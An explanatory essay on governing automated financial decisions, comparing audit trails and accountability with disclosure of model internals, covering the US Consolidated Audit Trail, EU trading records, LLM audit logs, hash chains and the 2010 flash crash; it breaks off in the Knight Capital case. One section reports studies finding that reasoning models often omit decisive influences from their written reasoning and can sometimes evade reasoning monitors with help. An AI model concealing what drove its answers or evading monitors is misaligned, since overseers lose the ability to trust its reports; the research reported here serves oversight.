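# Audit Trails and Accountability or Disclosure of Model Internals: Governing Automated Decisions in Finance

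## What are the two ways of governing an automated decision system?

Financial firms now use software for many decisions that their staff once made. Programs send orders to stock exchanges, calculate how much collateral a trader must post, and accept or refuse loan applications. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or largely determines it. This includes software that produces a credit score which a loan officer follows almost every time. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also count any software that supplies information a person then uses to decide. The stricter rules in the European Union's data protection law are narrower, applying only to significant decisions in which no person takes part.

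Regulators can govern automated decision systems in two broad ways. They can require a firm to keep records of what the system did, name a person who answers for it, and correct errors quickly. Or they can require the firm to disclose how the system turns inputs into outputs, whether to the regulator, other firms, the people it judges, or the public. Many rulebooks contain some of each. Disclosure is harder to require than the first approach when a model is too complex for anyone to explain, or when revealing it would lose its owner money or invite cheating.

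Five kinds of regulated firm recur in the argument. A broker places orders in the market for its clients. An exchange runs the market and matches buyers with sellers. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade so that neither suffers if the other fails. To do this, it collects collateral, called margin, and contributions to a shared default fund. A bank takes deposits, makes loans and holds capital against its losses. A rating agency grades how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The public authority that oversees any of these firms is called its supervisor. The *WFE Response to the FSB’s consultation on Sound Practices* (2026) puts the margin and default-fund money behind positions at WFE member clearing houses at about $1.4 trillion. The WFE is the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, and the FSB is the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates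 financial regulation between countries.

### Transparency, explanation and auditability

A model's internals are the source code, formulas, coefficients, weights and parameters that turn its inputs into outputs. An explanation, by contrast, is an account of why the system produced a given output. Once a complex model has produced an output, firms usually explain it with an explanation method, a technique that summarises the model's behaviour.

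*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, explainability and auditability, which people often treat as the same thing. It defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and explainability as making the system's processes understandable to people. Under its definition, a system is auditable if it and the processes around it can be independently assessed against a standard set beforehand, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable.

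Transparency, explanation and auditability are different properties, as three imaginary lenders illustrate. The first publishes every weight of its neural network, a model that computes through layers of adjustable numbers. It is transparent, but an applicant it refused still doesn't know why. The second sends each refused applicant a clear letter of reasons but keeps no copy of the data or the model version behind the letter, so nobody can check whether the reasons were true. The third keeps its model secret and gives no reasons, but it is auditable because it preserves every input, output and version and lets an independent examiner test them against a written standard.

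The two approaches are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Verma and colleagues list the opacity of complex models among the main obstacles to auditing them. The law firm Pinsent Masons, advising financial companies, ties auditability closely to explainability and takes it to mean that a system should not be a "black box", whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. A regulator who asks for "auditable AI" may therefore want either good logs or access to the model's internal workings.

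### Records, a responsible person and adaptability

Cobbe and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a professional body or the public, and each needs different information. In finance, this approach has three parts.

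Records come in the form of an audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, system version, outputs and human actions from which someone can reconstruct a decision. Cobbe and colleagues would start it well before the decision, with records at each of four stages in a system's life: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. These records would cover why the firm wanted the system, what it bought and from whom, how it chose and cleaned the training data, what happened in use, and what later audits found. The information should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, because too many logs can hide a fault.

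A responsible person gives the forum somebody to question. The World Federation of Exchanges wants authorised individuals or governing bodies to stay responsible however much AI contributes to the decision. If nobody is responsible, even a perfect log may lead to no consequences. The responsible person also needs the log, because without it they have little evidence to use in answering the forum's questions.

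Adaptability is the ability of the firm and its supervisor to notice that the system or its surroundings have changed, and to alter the controls in time. It is easy to overlook because it can be missing while the other parts are in order. For example, suppose a credit model was trained on data from years of low interest rates. When rates rise, borrowers who used to repay begin to default, but the model keeps working as designed. The audit trail is complete and the responsible executive is in post, but losses grow until someone with the authority to change or stop the model compares its predictions with results.

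### What a firm discloses, and to whom

A demand to "open the model" doesn't specify what a firm must disclose. The fullest disclosure is the source code or the trained weights, which reveal different things. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the source code of a machine-learning system exposes only the learning method, because the decision rule comes from the data. A supervisor who had the code but not the weights would know how the lender built its rule but not what the rule is. Instead of code or weights, a firm can disclose documentation (purpose, data, design and test results), a list of the factors that affect decisions, or the reasons for one decision.

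The other choice is who receives the material. The possible recipients are internal validators, the supervisor, counterparties, the person affected, and the public. Internal validators are employees who test a model they neither built nor run. Counterparties are firms that trade with the model's owner or pay charges that the model sets. The grid shows what each recipient could do with each kind of material.

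| | Internal validators | Supervisor | Counterparties | Person affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code or weights** | Rerun and stress the model | Test it, given the staff and data | Recompute their own charges | Little, without expert help | Test it independently, or game it |
| **Documentation** | Challenge design and data choices | Compare the design with the rules | Judge when charges may jump | Learn the system's purpose | Compare firms |
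| **List of factors** | Look for missing or improper inputs | Look for forbidden inputs | See which of their positions matter | Know which data to check | Debate what ought to count |
| **Reasons for one decision** | Trace an odd result | Investigate a complaint | Dispute a charge | Correct an error or contest the result | Seldom suitable, since the data are private |

Gaming, in the top right-hand cell, means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from a known rule without improving what the rule is meant to measure. The risks of gaming and of exposing trade secrets both tend to grow as the audience widens. A supervisor's staff can keep a formula confidential, but a firm cannot take back one it has published. The usefulness of disclosure depends instead on the audience's skill and power. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical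 audience, so giving weights to people who cannot read them achieves little. Access can also be partial. Where code is commercially sensitive, Pinsent Masons expects that an auditor will probably still need enough information to see how the model, its inputs and its outputs relate.

### One trading program and one credit score

When an inspector examines a broker's order-placing algorithm or a bank's credit score, the documents in the inspector's file depend on the approach the rules follow.

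| | Records and accountability | Disclosure of internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Order-placing algorithm** | Time-stamped market data received; orders sent, changed and cancelled; software version and limits in force; alerts and who responded; test and change history; name of the person responsible | Source code and parameters, with weights if the program learned from data; description of the strategy; list of signals it reacts to; explanation of a chosen order |
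| **Credit score** | Applicant's data and where they came from; model version, score and cut-off; any override by staff; validation reports; later defaults and complaints; name of the person responsible | Scoring formula or weights; description of the training data; list of factors; main reasons for this applicant's score |

Suppose a trading program sold heavily into a falling market for seven minutes. The log shows that a price feed froze, that the program kept selling against the frozen price, and that two alerts reached the trading desk before anyone stopped it. The cause is an instruction in the code to reuse the last price whenever no new one arrives. An inspector who had only the log would know what happened and who was slow to respond, but would have to infer the fault. If the inspector had only the code, they might overlook the instruction, because it looks harmless until a feed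 freezes, and they wouldn't learn about the ignored alerts.

If a bank clerk leaves a digit out of an applicant's income, only the record of inputs will show the mistake, because nothing in the formula is wrong. If instead the formula gives heavy weight to postcode, and postcode tracks ethnicity, anyone reading the formula can see that weight at once. Each applicant's file will look regular by itself, so someone reading the records can find the pattern only by comparing outcomes across many applicants, which requires data on their ethnicity.

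The two approaches overlap. A firm can rerun an old decision only if it has kept the version of the model that made it, so a good audit trail may require the firm to archive the model's internals, even if no outsider ever reads them.

### How the dispute developed

For about twenty years, legal scholars mostly responded to automated decisions by calling for more transparency. Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued instead that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They gave four reasons. First, secrecy is sometimes legitimate, as when a tax authority hides the signs of evasion it looks for, or a lender protects its underwriting formula. Second, reading and testing code often cannot establish how a program will behave unless its designers planned for such checks. Third, where a process involves chance,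 an operator can rerun it until a favoured result appears, and the published code will not reveal this. Fourth, a system that keeps learning may have changed before anyone finishes analysing what its owner disclosed.

They proposed procedural regularity instead. The operator applies the same rule to every case, fixes and records it before knowing whom it will affect, can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and cannot control any random element. The operator can use cryptography to prove much of this while keeping the rule secret. Before seeing any applicant, a lender could publish a cryptographic commitment to its formula, which hides the formula but makes any later change detectable. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify a statement without seeing the data behind it, to show that the committed formula produced each score.

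Even so, Kroll and colleagues only partly supported relying on records. They were almost as critical of black-box auditing, in which a tester varies the inputs and watches the outputs, and they noted that testers who can see the code search for faults more effectively. They also conceded that procedural regularity cannot make a rule good, since a lender can apply a discriminatory formula with perfect consistency. They offered other technical tools to address discrimination, but Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that such tools cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes by themselves, because the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code.

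Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, disputed the idea behind demands for disclosure, that seeing a system makes it possible to govern it. They listed ten limits of transparency. Disclosure changes nothing if the firm can ignore the shame and nobody has the power to act. It can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones. It burdens individuals with work that a regulator could do for them. Even insiders may not understand what they see, and the article's strongest evidence for this is that engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems could not say where the errors arose. Ananny and Crawford wanted overseers to look across a system, at the people, institutions and data around the model, though they accepted that holding a system to account may require access to its code. Their cases come largely from technology and media companies, which seldom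 face a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers, so their point about powerless audiences applies only partly to finance.

Cobbe and colleagues turned this idea of looking across into something closer to a procedure, which they call reviewability. They modelled it on English administrative law, which courts use to review the decisions of public bodies. A judge in such a case generally asks whether the authority reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. The judge checks, for example, whether the authority considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether its facts were accurate. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, yet courts have been able to review decisions without seeing into the minds of the people who made them. To apply the relevance test to software, a reviewer examines the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs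 for the case, and most of that work requires no understanding of the model's mechanics. Cobbe and colleagues apply the method to private firms without claiming that public-law standards bind them. The method relies heavily on good records, and they warn that incomplete ones can lead an investigator to the wrong fault.

### Who favours which approach now

The strongest demands for explanation in finance come from people who doubt that anyone can be accountable for a decision they do not understand. Finance Watch's *Response to Consultation*, an advocacy group's 2026 submission to the FSB, argues that financial regulation rests on establishing causes in individual cases, while AI draws conclusions from correlations across many cases. If nobody can explain a credit assessment or an insurance price, customers, investors and regulators will struggle to detect errors and bias. The group wants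 robust explainability requirements and considers voluntary good practice insufficient. The contrast with older methods may be exaggerated, since conventional credit scores also estimate default risk from proxies such as income and credit history. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a similar aim but argues for models simple enough to read in the first place.

Explainability also comes first in a framework proposed for market infrastructure, the exchanges, clearing houses, settlement systems and trade repositories on which markets run. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in financial market infrastructures*, published in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures* in March 2026, Cruz Lopez bases the framework on explainability, data stewardship, governance and ethics (EDGE). Cruz Lopez is concerned because these institutions provide something close to a public good and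 AI is already used in tasks such as fraud detection and setting margin. Heijmans, Hellqvist and Laine (2026), introducing the issue in *Editor's Letter*, summarise the argument as being that supervision cannot be effective, or the infrastructure legitimate, without responsible design. The framework is compatible with accountability, since governance is one of its four principles. An earlier report from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, grouped its participants' ideas under nearly the same headings, and some participants described cases in which a firm would choose an explainable model over an opaque one that performed better.

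By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the operators of exchanges and clearing houses, asks for technology-neutral rules and sees no need to overhaul the existing ones. The practical controls it lists include audit trails, validation, access controls and continuous monitoring, with explainability checks added for higher-risk uses. Its members would bear the cost of any stricter duty to disclose, which is a reason to read its preference for existing rules with some care. *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) reports that the FSB's draft practices of June 2026 let firms consider either more explainable AI or compensating controls, such as usage limits and extra testing. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported the final version that October.

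Firms that buy their models face a more practical difficulty with disclosure. The exchanges' federation says its members struggle to see into suppliers' proprietary AI systems and datasets, and that standard contracts with global technology companies leave limited room to negotiate. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) suggests that standard vendor documents, such as model cards, data cards and certifications, could give buyers some of the missing information. An exchange that does not hold a purchased model's weights cannot give them to its supervisor, but it can still log what the system did.

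## What does an audit trail record, and what can be rebuilt from it?

Stock markets keep some of the most detailed records of automated decisions in finance. In the United States, these records go into one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) conceived it after the "flash crash" of 2010, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Seeks Comments on Reining In CAT* (2026). Exchanges and brokers report each step of an order for shares or listed options to the database. It holds extensive evidence of what trading programs did but almost none of how they decided.

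### One order through the Consolidated Audit Trail

Suppose a client asks Broker A to buy 10,000 shares. A's program splits the order into small pieces and sends one piece of 300 shares through Broker B to an exchange. The entries for that piece might look like this, with the wording simplified and the numbers invented.

| Time stamp | Event | Reported by | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Client's order arrives | Broker A | Order A1, client code |
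| 10:00:00.200 | Program splits off 300 shares | Broker A | Order A1-7, parent A1 |
| 10:00:00.210 | A sends the piece to B | Broker A | Order A1-7, route R55 |
| 10:00:00.150 | B accepts it | Broker B | Route R55, order B9 |
| 10:00:00.160 | B sends it to the exchange | Broker B | Order B9, route R88 |
| 10:00:00.231 | Exchange accepts it | Exchange | Route R88, order X3 |
| 10:00:00.232 | Exchange matches it with a seller | Exchange | Order X3, price, size |

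Each firm reports only its own steps, under its own order numbers. The database's operator then links reports that share a number, a method that the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". The operator gives every event in the chain the same identifier, the CAT-Order-ID, so a regulator can retrieve the order's full history in a single search.

In the table, B accepts the piece 60 milliseconds before A sends it, though nobody has broken a rule. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, or within one second for events that a person enters by hand. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists the same limits in the SEC's latest proposal for the trail. Two brokers can both meet the 50-millisecond limit and still disagree by up to 100 milliseconds. This does little harm within one chain, because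 route R55 proves that A sent the piece before B received it. Unrelated orders have no such link, so if orders at two brokers carry stamps 40 milliseconds apart, the trail doesn't show which came first. A trading program can send many orders in that time.

Regulators also have to wait for the links. The operator used to link events provisionally on the day after the trade, but under cost-cutting changes that the SEC approved in March 2026, it does so only on request. The final, corrected links now arrive on the sixth day after the trade. A regulator can get links sooner by ordering a special run, at an estimated cost of $8,000 to $12,000. Once the second day after the trade has begun, a run usually takes about 14 hours. Ending the daily provisional links saves $2 million to $3 million a year. The saving seems worth the delay for routine surveillance, since the CAT's predecessor for share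 orders delivered its data only on the eighth day, but less so on the morning after a crash.

Since December 2024, the operator has not had to link the quotes of options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and whose programs constantly revise their prices. Regulators still receive the quotes, but as individual, unlinked records. The exchanges have also asked for permission to delete most of the trail's data after three years instead of the six required by the original plan.

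### How European records identify the algorithm

The European Union has no single database of this kind. Its trading law, MiFID II, relies on technical standards that began to apply in January 2018. One of them, RTS 24, required each exchange to keep its order records available to its national regulator. Another, RTS 25, limited clock error to 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading firms, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for trading by voice or by hand. The clocks of two high-frequency firms could therefore differ by at most 0.2 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds for two American brokers.

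RTS 24 also required a record of who made each decision. One field identifies the person or algorithm at the exchange's member firm responsible for the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for executing it. When a bank trades with its own money, and a trader picks the share but a program places the orders, the first field holds the trader's code and the second the program's. The CAT has no equivalent fields. However, the RTS 24 fields cover only the exchange's own member. In the earlier example, they would identify a program at Broker B but not the one at Broker A that divided the order.

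A firm must give a separate identifier to each set of software or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm. A regulator can use the identifier to gather everything one program did across several markets, which helps when the program has gone wrong. But the identifier doesn't contain the program's settings, so someone could double the speed at which the program sells without changing its identifier. For a program that learns from data, it also omits the weights in use at the time and the signals that led to an order. Another standard, RTS 6, partly fills the gap by requiring firms to record each material change to their trading software, including its date, what changed, and who made and approved it. The firm keeps this record itself, and an investigator has to match it to the exchange's records, which still won't show the reason for any particular order.

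### A fuller trail for an AI system

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a trail that starts much earlier than an order record. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. In their example, a bank adapts one to answer customers' mortgage questions. A customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters then reject the recommended mortgage as unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it. In many firms, those facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

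Their remedy is a single chronological log of both technical events and human decisions. Software writes the technical entries automatically as engineers train, test and release the model. People use a short form to add three other kinds of entry: approvals, waivers and attestations. A waiver allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a signed statement such as "the evaluation is complete". Every entry records the time, the person or system that acted, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The table applies the scheme to the mortgage assistant, with a last row added for staff overrides.

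| Entry | What it holds | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset approval | Source and version of the training data, approver, conditions | Whether the bank had cleared the data for this use |
| Training and evaluation | Code version, settings, test results | What the bank knew about the model's faults before release |
| Release approval or waiver | Owner, rationale, permitted users, expiry date | Whether this customer was inside the approved group |
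| Configuration change | Prompt template, output settings, data sources and tools available | Whether someone altered the assistant before the complaint |
| Request and response | Time, model version, prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls, answer | What the assistant had in front of it and what it did |
| Human override | Original output, changed output, employee, reason | Whether the error began with the model or the employee |

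For a single disputed decision, the request-and-response entry matters most. A mortgage assistant may look up today's interest rates, retrieve a policy document, and call a calculator before it answers. If the rate table was out of date, the model may have reasoned correctly from a wrong number. The log must contain the retrieved text or a reference to a preserved copy, because the bank will have replaced the table by the time anyone complains. Decisions are harder to reconstruct when they involve an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. Its log should include each tool call, the data sent, the reply, and the permission under which the agent acted, because an error in the second step may not cause harm until the ninth.

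Full logs like these collect a lot of private information. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping redacted summaries and digital fingerprints of the sensitive text in the shared trail, and the originals in a more restricted store. A fingerprint can confirm that a prompt someone produces later matches the original, but nobody can recover the prompt from it. If the bank deletes the originals after 90 days, the trail will still pass verification, but the bank will be unable to reconstruct the conversation.

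The paper comes with a small open-source program that adds such logging to common AI tools, so the engineering looks manageable. The researchers did not test whether the trail helps in a real investigation, and they leave for future work the question of whether people behave differently when a trail exists.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A log is weak evidence if the firm under investigation can edit it without being detected. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data and that changes if the data change. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

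Ojewale and colleagues use a standard hash function called SHA-256. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. In this example, a lender starts its chain at 100 and logs three events.

| Entry | Event | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approves model version 4 | 7 × 100 + 4 = 704 | 704 |
| 2 | Manager sets the pass mark at 600 | 7 × 704 + 600 = 5,528 | 528 |
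| 3 | Applicant scores 612; lender refuses | 7 × 528 + 612 = 4,308 | 308 |

The refusal was a mistake, since 612 is above 600. To hide it, an employee changes the pass mark in entry 2 to 620. An auditor who repeats the arithmetic now gets 7 × 704 + 620 = 5,548, whose last three digits are 548, but the log has 528. The employee could change the stored hash to 548 as well, but then entry 3 would be wrong, because 7 × 548 + 612 gives 448 and the log has 308. The employee would therefore have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

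Someone with full control of the log can do exactly that. A chain ending in 448 would pass the auditor's check, because all its arithmetic is consistent. The lender can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as a time-stamping service or its supervisor. The outsider holds 308, the rewritten chain ends in 448, and the forgery is plain. The same precaution guards against deletion from the end. Without entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still agree with each other, so replaying the chain reveals the missing refusal only to an auditor who knows where the chain should have ended. (The toy function has a flaw of its own, as a pass mark of 1,600 would also produce 528. With SHA-256, finding a second entry that yields the same hash is beyond any practical computation.)

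A hash chain protects only what somebody has written down. If a manager waives a test over the telephone and nobody logs the waiver, the chain is still valid but the record is incomplete. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the chain preserves the wrong figure. Order records are partly protected against such problems because both brokers report the same event. If Broker A fails to report routing an order to Broker B, Broker B's report of receiving it has no match, and the gap is visible. A lender's internal log lacks this protection because nobody outside the lender files a matching report when its committee approves a model. A supervisor who wants the same protection has to compare the log with other evidence, such as the applicant's payslip, the committee's minutes or the model vendor's invoices.

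### When a recorded decision will not replay

Replay means running the old inputs through the old system to check whether it produces the old output. This is straightforward for a conventional credit score because the formula is fixed, so the same inputs give the same score every time. Three features of newer systems can make replay fail.

One is randomness. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted draw, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can switch the draw off and make the model always take the most likely word, but this may not be enough. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the draw switched off and received 80 different answers. The answers differed because computers round numbers slightly as they add them, the rounding depends on the order of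 the additions, and the order depended on how many other users' requests the server was handling. After the team rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched. A firm that runs its own model can therefore replay its answers exactly if it accepts some loss of speed.

Retraining is a simpler obstacle to rebuilding a past decision. A firm that updates its fraud model every night must archive a new version every day, along with whatever else the model used, including the document index and the instructions around the prompt.

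A decision is hardest to rebuild when the bank used a model on a vendor's servers, because the bank doesn't have the weights. The vendor may retire the version or change the software around it, leaving the bank's log with the name of a system that no longer exists. Ojewale and colleagues propose that each company in the supply chain publish signed references to its own log, so that an auditor can confirm which version a client was using without seeing the vendor's secrets. The bank still could not run that version again unless its contract required the vendor to keep it available.

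Trading adds a complication because orders move prices. A firm can replay the recorded market data through its program to see which orders the program sends. But if the repaired program sends different orders from the original, the recording no longer shows what other traders would have done.

When exact replay fails, an investigator can sometimes run the case many times and compare the results. If a loan assistant refuses the same applicant in 990 of 1,000 runs, the refusal was not due to chance. If it refuses in only 520, the decision was close to random, which is a serious problem for the lender that a single replay would not have revealed. In either case, the firm needs to have stored the original output, because reruns cannot establish what the system told the customer.

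### Whether a model's written reasoning belongs in the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and firms often hear that they should log it. This text may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like the missing reason for the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was, if anything, longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Both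 models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the results show that fluent and detailed reasoning can omit a decisive influence. In a lender's file, that influence might be a loan officer's note or an applicant's surname.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a more favourable result for harder tasks. It distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer from reasoning that only justifies one. When models had to work through a problem in writing to solve it, they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the text, and succeeded only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions on how to evade it. A log of reasoning may therefore be better evidence about a long calculation or a many-step task than about a quick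 yes-or-no loan decision, which a model can often make without writing anything.

It is sensible to keep the model's written reasoning as a lead for investigators and to test it. If the text attributes a refusal to high debts, the lender can lower the debts in a copy of the application and see whether the answer changes. Some vendors supply only a summary of the reasoning, so the log is one step further from the computation. In Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, the rationale field is for the person who approved a change. Even a complete trail establishes the order of events without proving that one caused another.

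Firms can also log the evidence that the model received, which doesn't depend on the model's own explanation of its answer. In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) tested a system that retrieves passages from company filings for a language model and records why it selected each one. On 145 financial questions, its citations matched the correct sources somewhat better than those of an ordinary keyword search, scoring about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the 426 passages it retrieved came from the wrong company's filings, compared with about a sixth and a fifth of the passages retrieved by two keyword methods. The answers were no more accurate, however, and all the methods that retrieved documents got only 10% to 12% right. The record is still useful because an auditor can check whether the model had received the right page when it erred, though not whether it used that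 page.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this logging mandatory. Ojewale and colleagues cite Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that regulators can check whether a system worked as its maker intended. In finance, the high-risk list covers software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, except software used to detect fraud, and software that prices life and health insurance for individuals. The list does not cover programs that route orders or set margin.

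The Act is vague about what a credit-scoring log must contain. It requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but it sets a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric identification systems. It does not require lenders to keep old model weights or make decisions replayable. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which would be of little use for a mortgage that goes wrong in its fourth year, but banks must keep theirs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

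Lenders also have more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

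### What the American trail costs, and who should run it

The CAT gives some idea of what comprehensive logging costs to run. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was $249 million. Two rounds of savings cut it to $188 million, of which $122 million was for cloud computing. The SEC attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, while the cloud bill stayed near $135 million a year, so the cloud cost per million events fell from about $1.25 to 88 cents. The total is still large because the rules require the operator to collect, check, link and store everything.

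Privacy has caused as much anger as cost. The trail originally held the names, addresses and birth dates of investors, including ordinary people not suspected of anything. In January 2026 the SEC ended that reporting and required the deletion of existing records, changes it expected to save another $7 million to $9 million a year. Coded customer identifiers remained in dispute. Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* that in July the American Securities Association used a leak of SEC case files to argue for removing retail investors' identifiers too. Because the leak involved case files, it is stronger evidence about how well the SEC guards information than about the trail's own security. Removing the codes would also make it harder for investigators to recognise one customer trading through several brokers.

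The parties have also fought over who pays. Under a funding model that the SEC approved in 2023, exchanges could pass their share of the cost on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck the model down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges do this, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The two-year replacement splits the cost of each transaction equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body involved, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

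In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to go much further, including whether to replace the trail with a different one, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary by the law firm Katten. On 20 November the SEC proposed to keep the trail and take it over. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC would repeal Rule 613, which makes the exchanges run the system, and have exchanges and brokers report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or its agent. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. Randall puts the intended saving at more than $100 million a year.

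Much of the industry wants the change. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for insular decisions and cost overruns, and Legis1 lists Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel among supporters of funding from Congress. These firms pay for the trail now or may have to, so their support is not surprising. There is also a good argument for the proposal. The SEC currently sets requirements that others pay for, and it would have more reason to economise if the money came from its own budget. The risk is that a future Congress could weaken market surveillance by cutting that budget. The SEC will take comments until 25 January 2027 and has set no date for a final rule, so the exchanges run the trail for now.

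## What did records reveal after market failures?

Official investigators have published detailed reports on five failures that show the uses and limits of records of automated systems. Four involved share trading and one involved the accounts of British post offices. Investigators worked out most of what had happened in each case, but in four of the five, somebody had received a warning before most of the harm occurred. The faults were more often in how a firm installed, changed or supervised its software than in the logic of a model.

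### Nearly five months to explain one afternoon

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece, when they collapsed at about 2:42 p.m. Over the next five minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 573 points, leaving it 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had to find out what caused these swings.

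In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) told senators two weeks after the plunge why its cause was hard to identify. She said that investors had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m. alone, and that an order in one market could set off programs trading other shares and derivatives within milliseconds. Her staff were collecting order records from various sources, but needed more data from brokers to link trades to particular accounts. Schapiro listed six working hypotheses and could not yet completely rule out a typing error or hacking. Stock-index futures had fallen before shares did, but she warned that this sequence did not identify the trigger.

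The two agencies published preliminary findings after 12 days. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released their full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. *A Step in the Right Direction*, a trade press column by Thomases, described dozens of regulators sifting through separate audit trails that did not match and were sometimes inaccurate or inaccessible. After the crash of October 1987, an official report appeared the following January. Its investigators had no modern computers, but they could concentrate on one or two markets and on a key day when about 600 million shares of New York Stock Exchange stocks were traded, compared with 10.3 billion on 6 May 2010.

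The final report traced the collapse to an investment company's order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. For example, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If the trading firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 200,000, it would try to sell 18,000, although no new buyers had arrived.

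The 2010 report left out large sell orders placed by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, although the exchange already had records of them. In 2015 the US authorities charged him with placing the orders while intending to cancel them, and said they had contributed to the crash.

Within two weeks of the crash, without waiting for an explanation, the stock exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. Such a pause works whatever caused the fall. The better records took much longer to arrange. The SEC's final rule requiring them, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), appeared in the Federal Register on 1 August 2012.

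### Warnings that nobody acted on

That same morning, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, an old function in the router.

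Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The function had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now send child orders indefinitely if activated.

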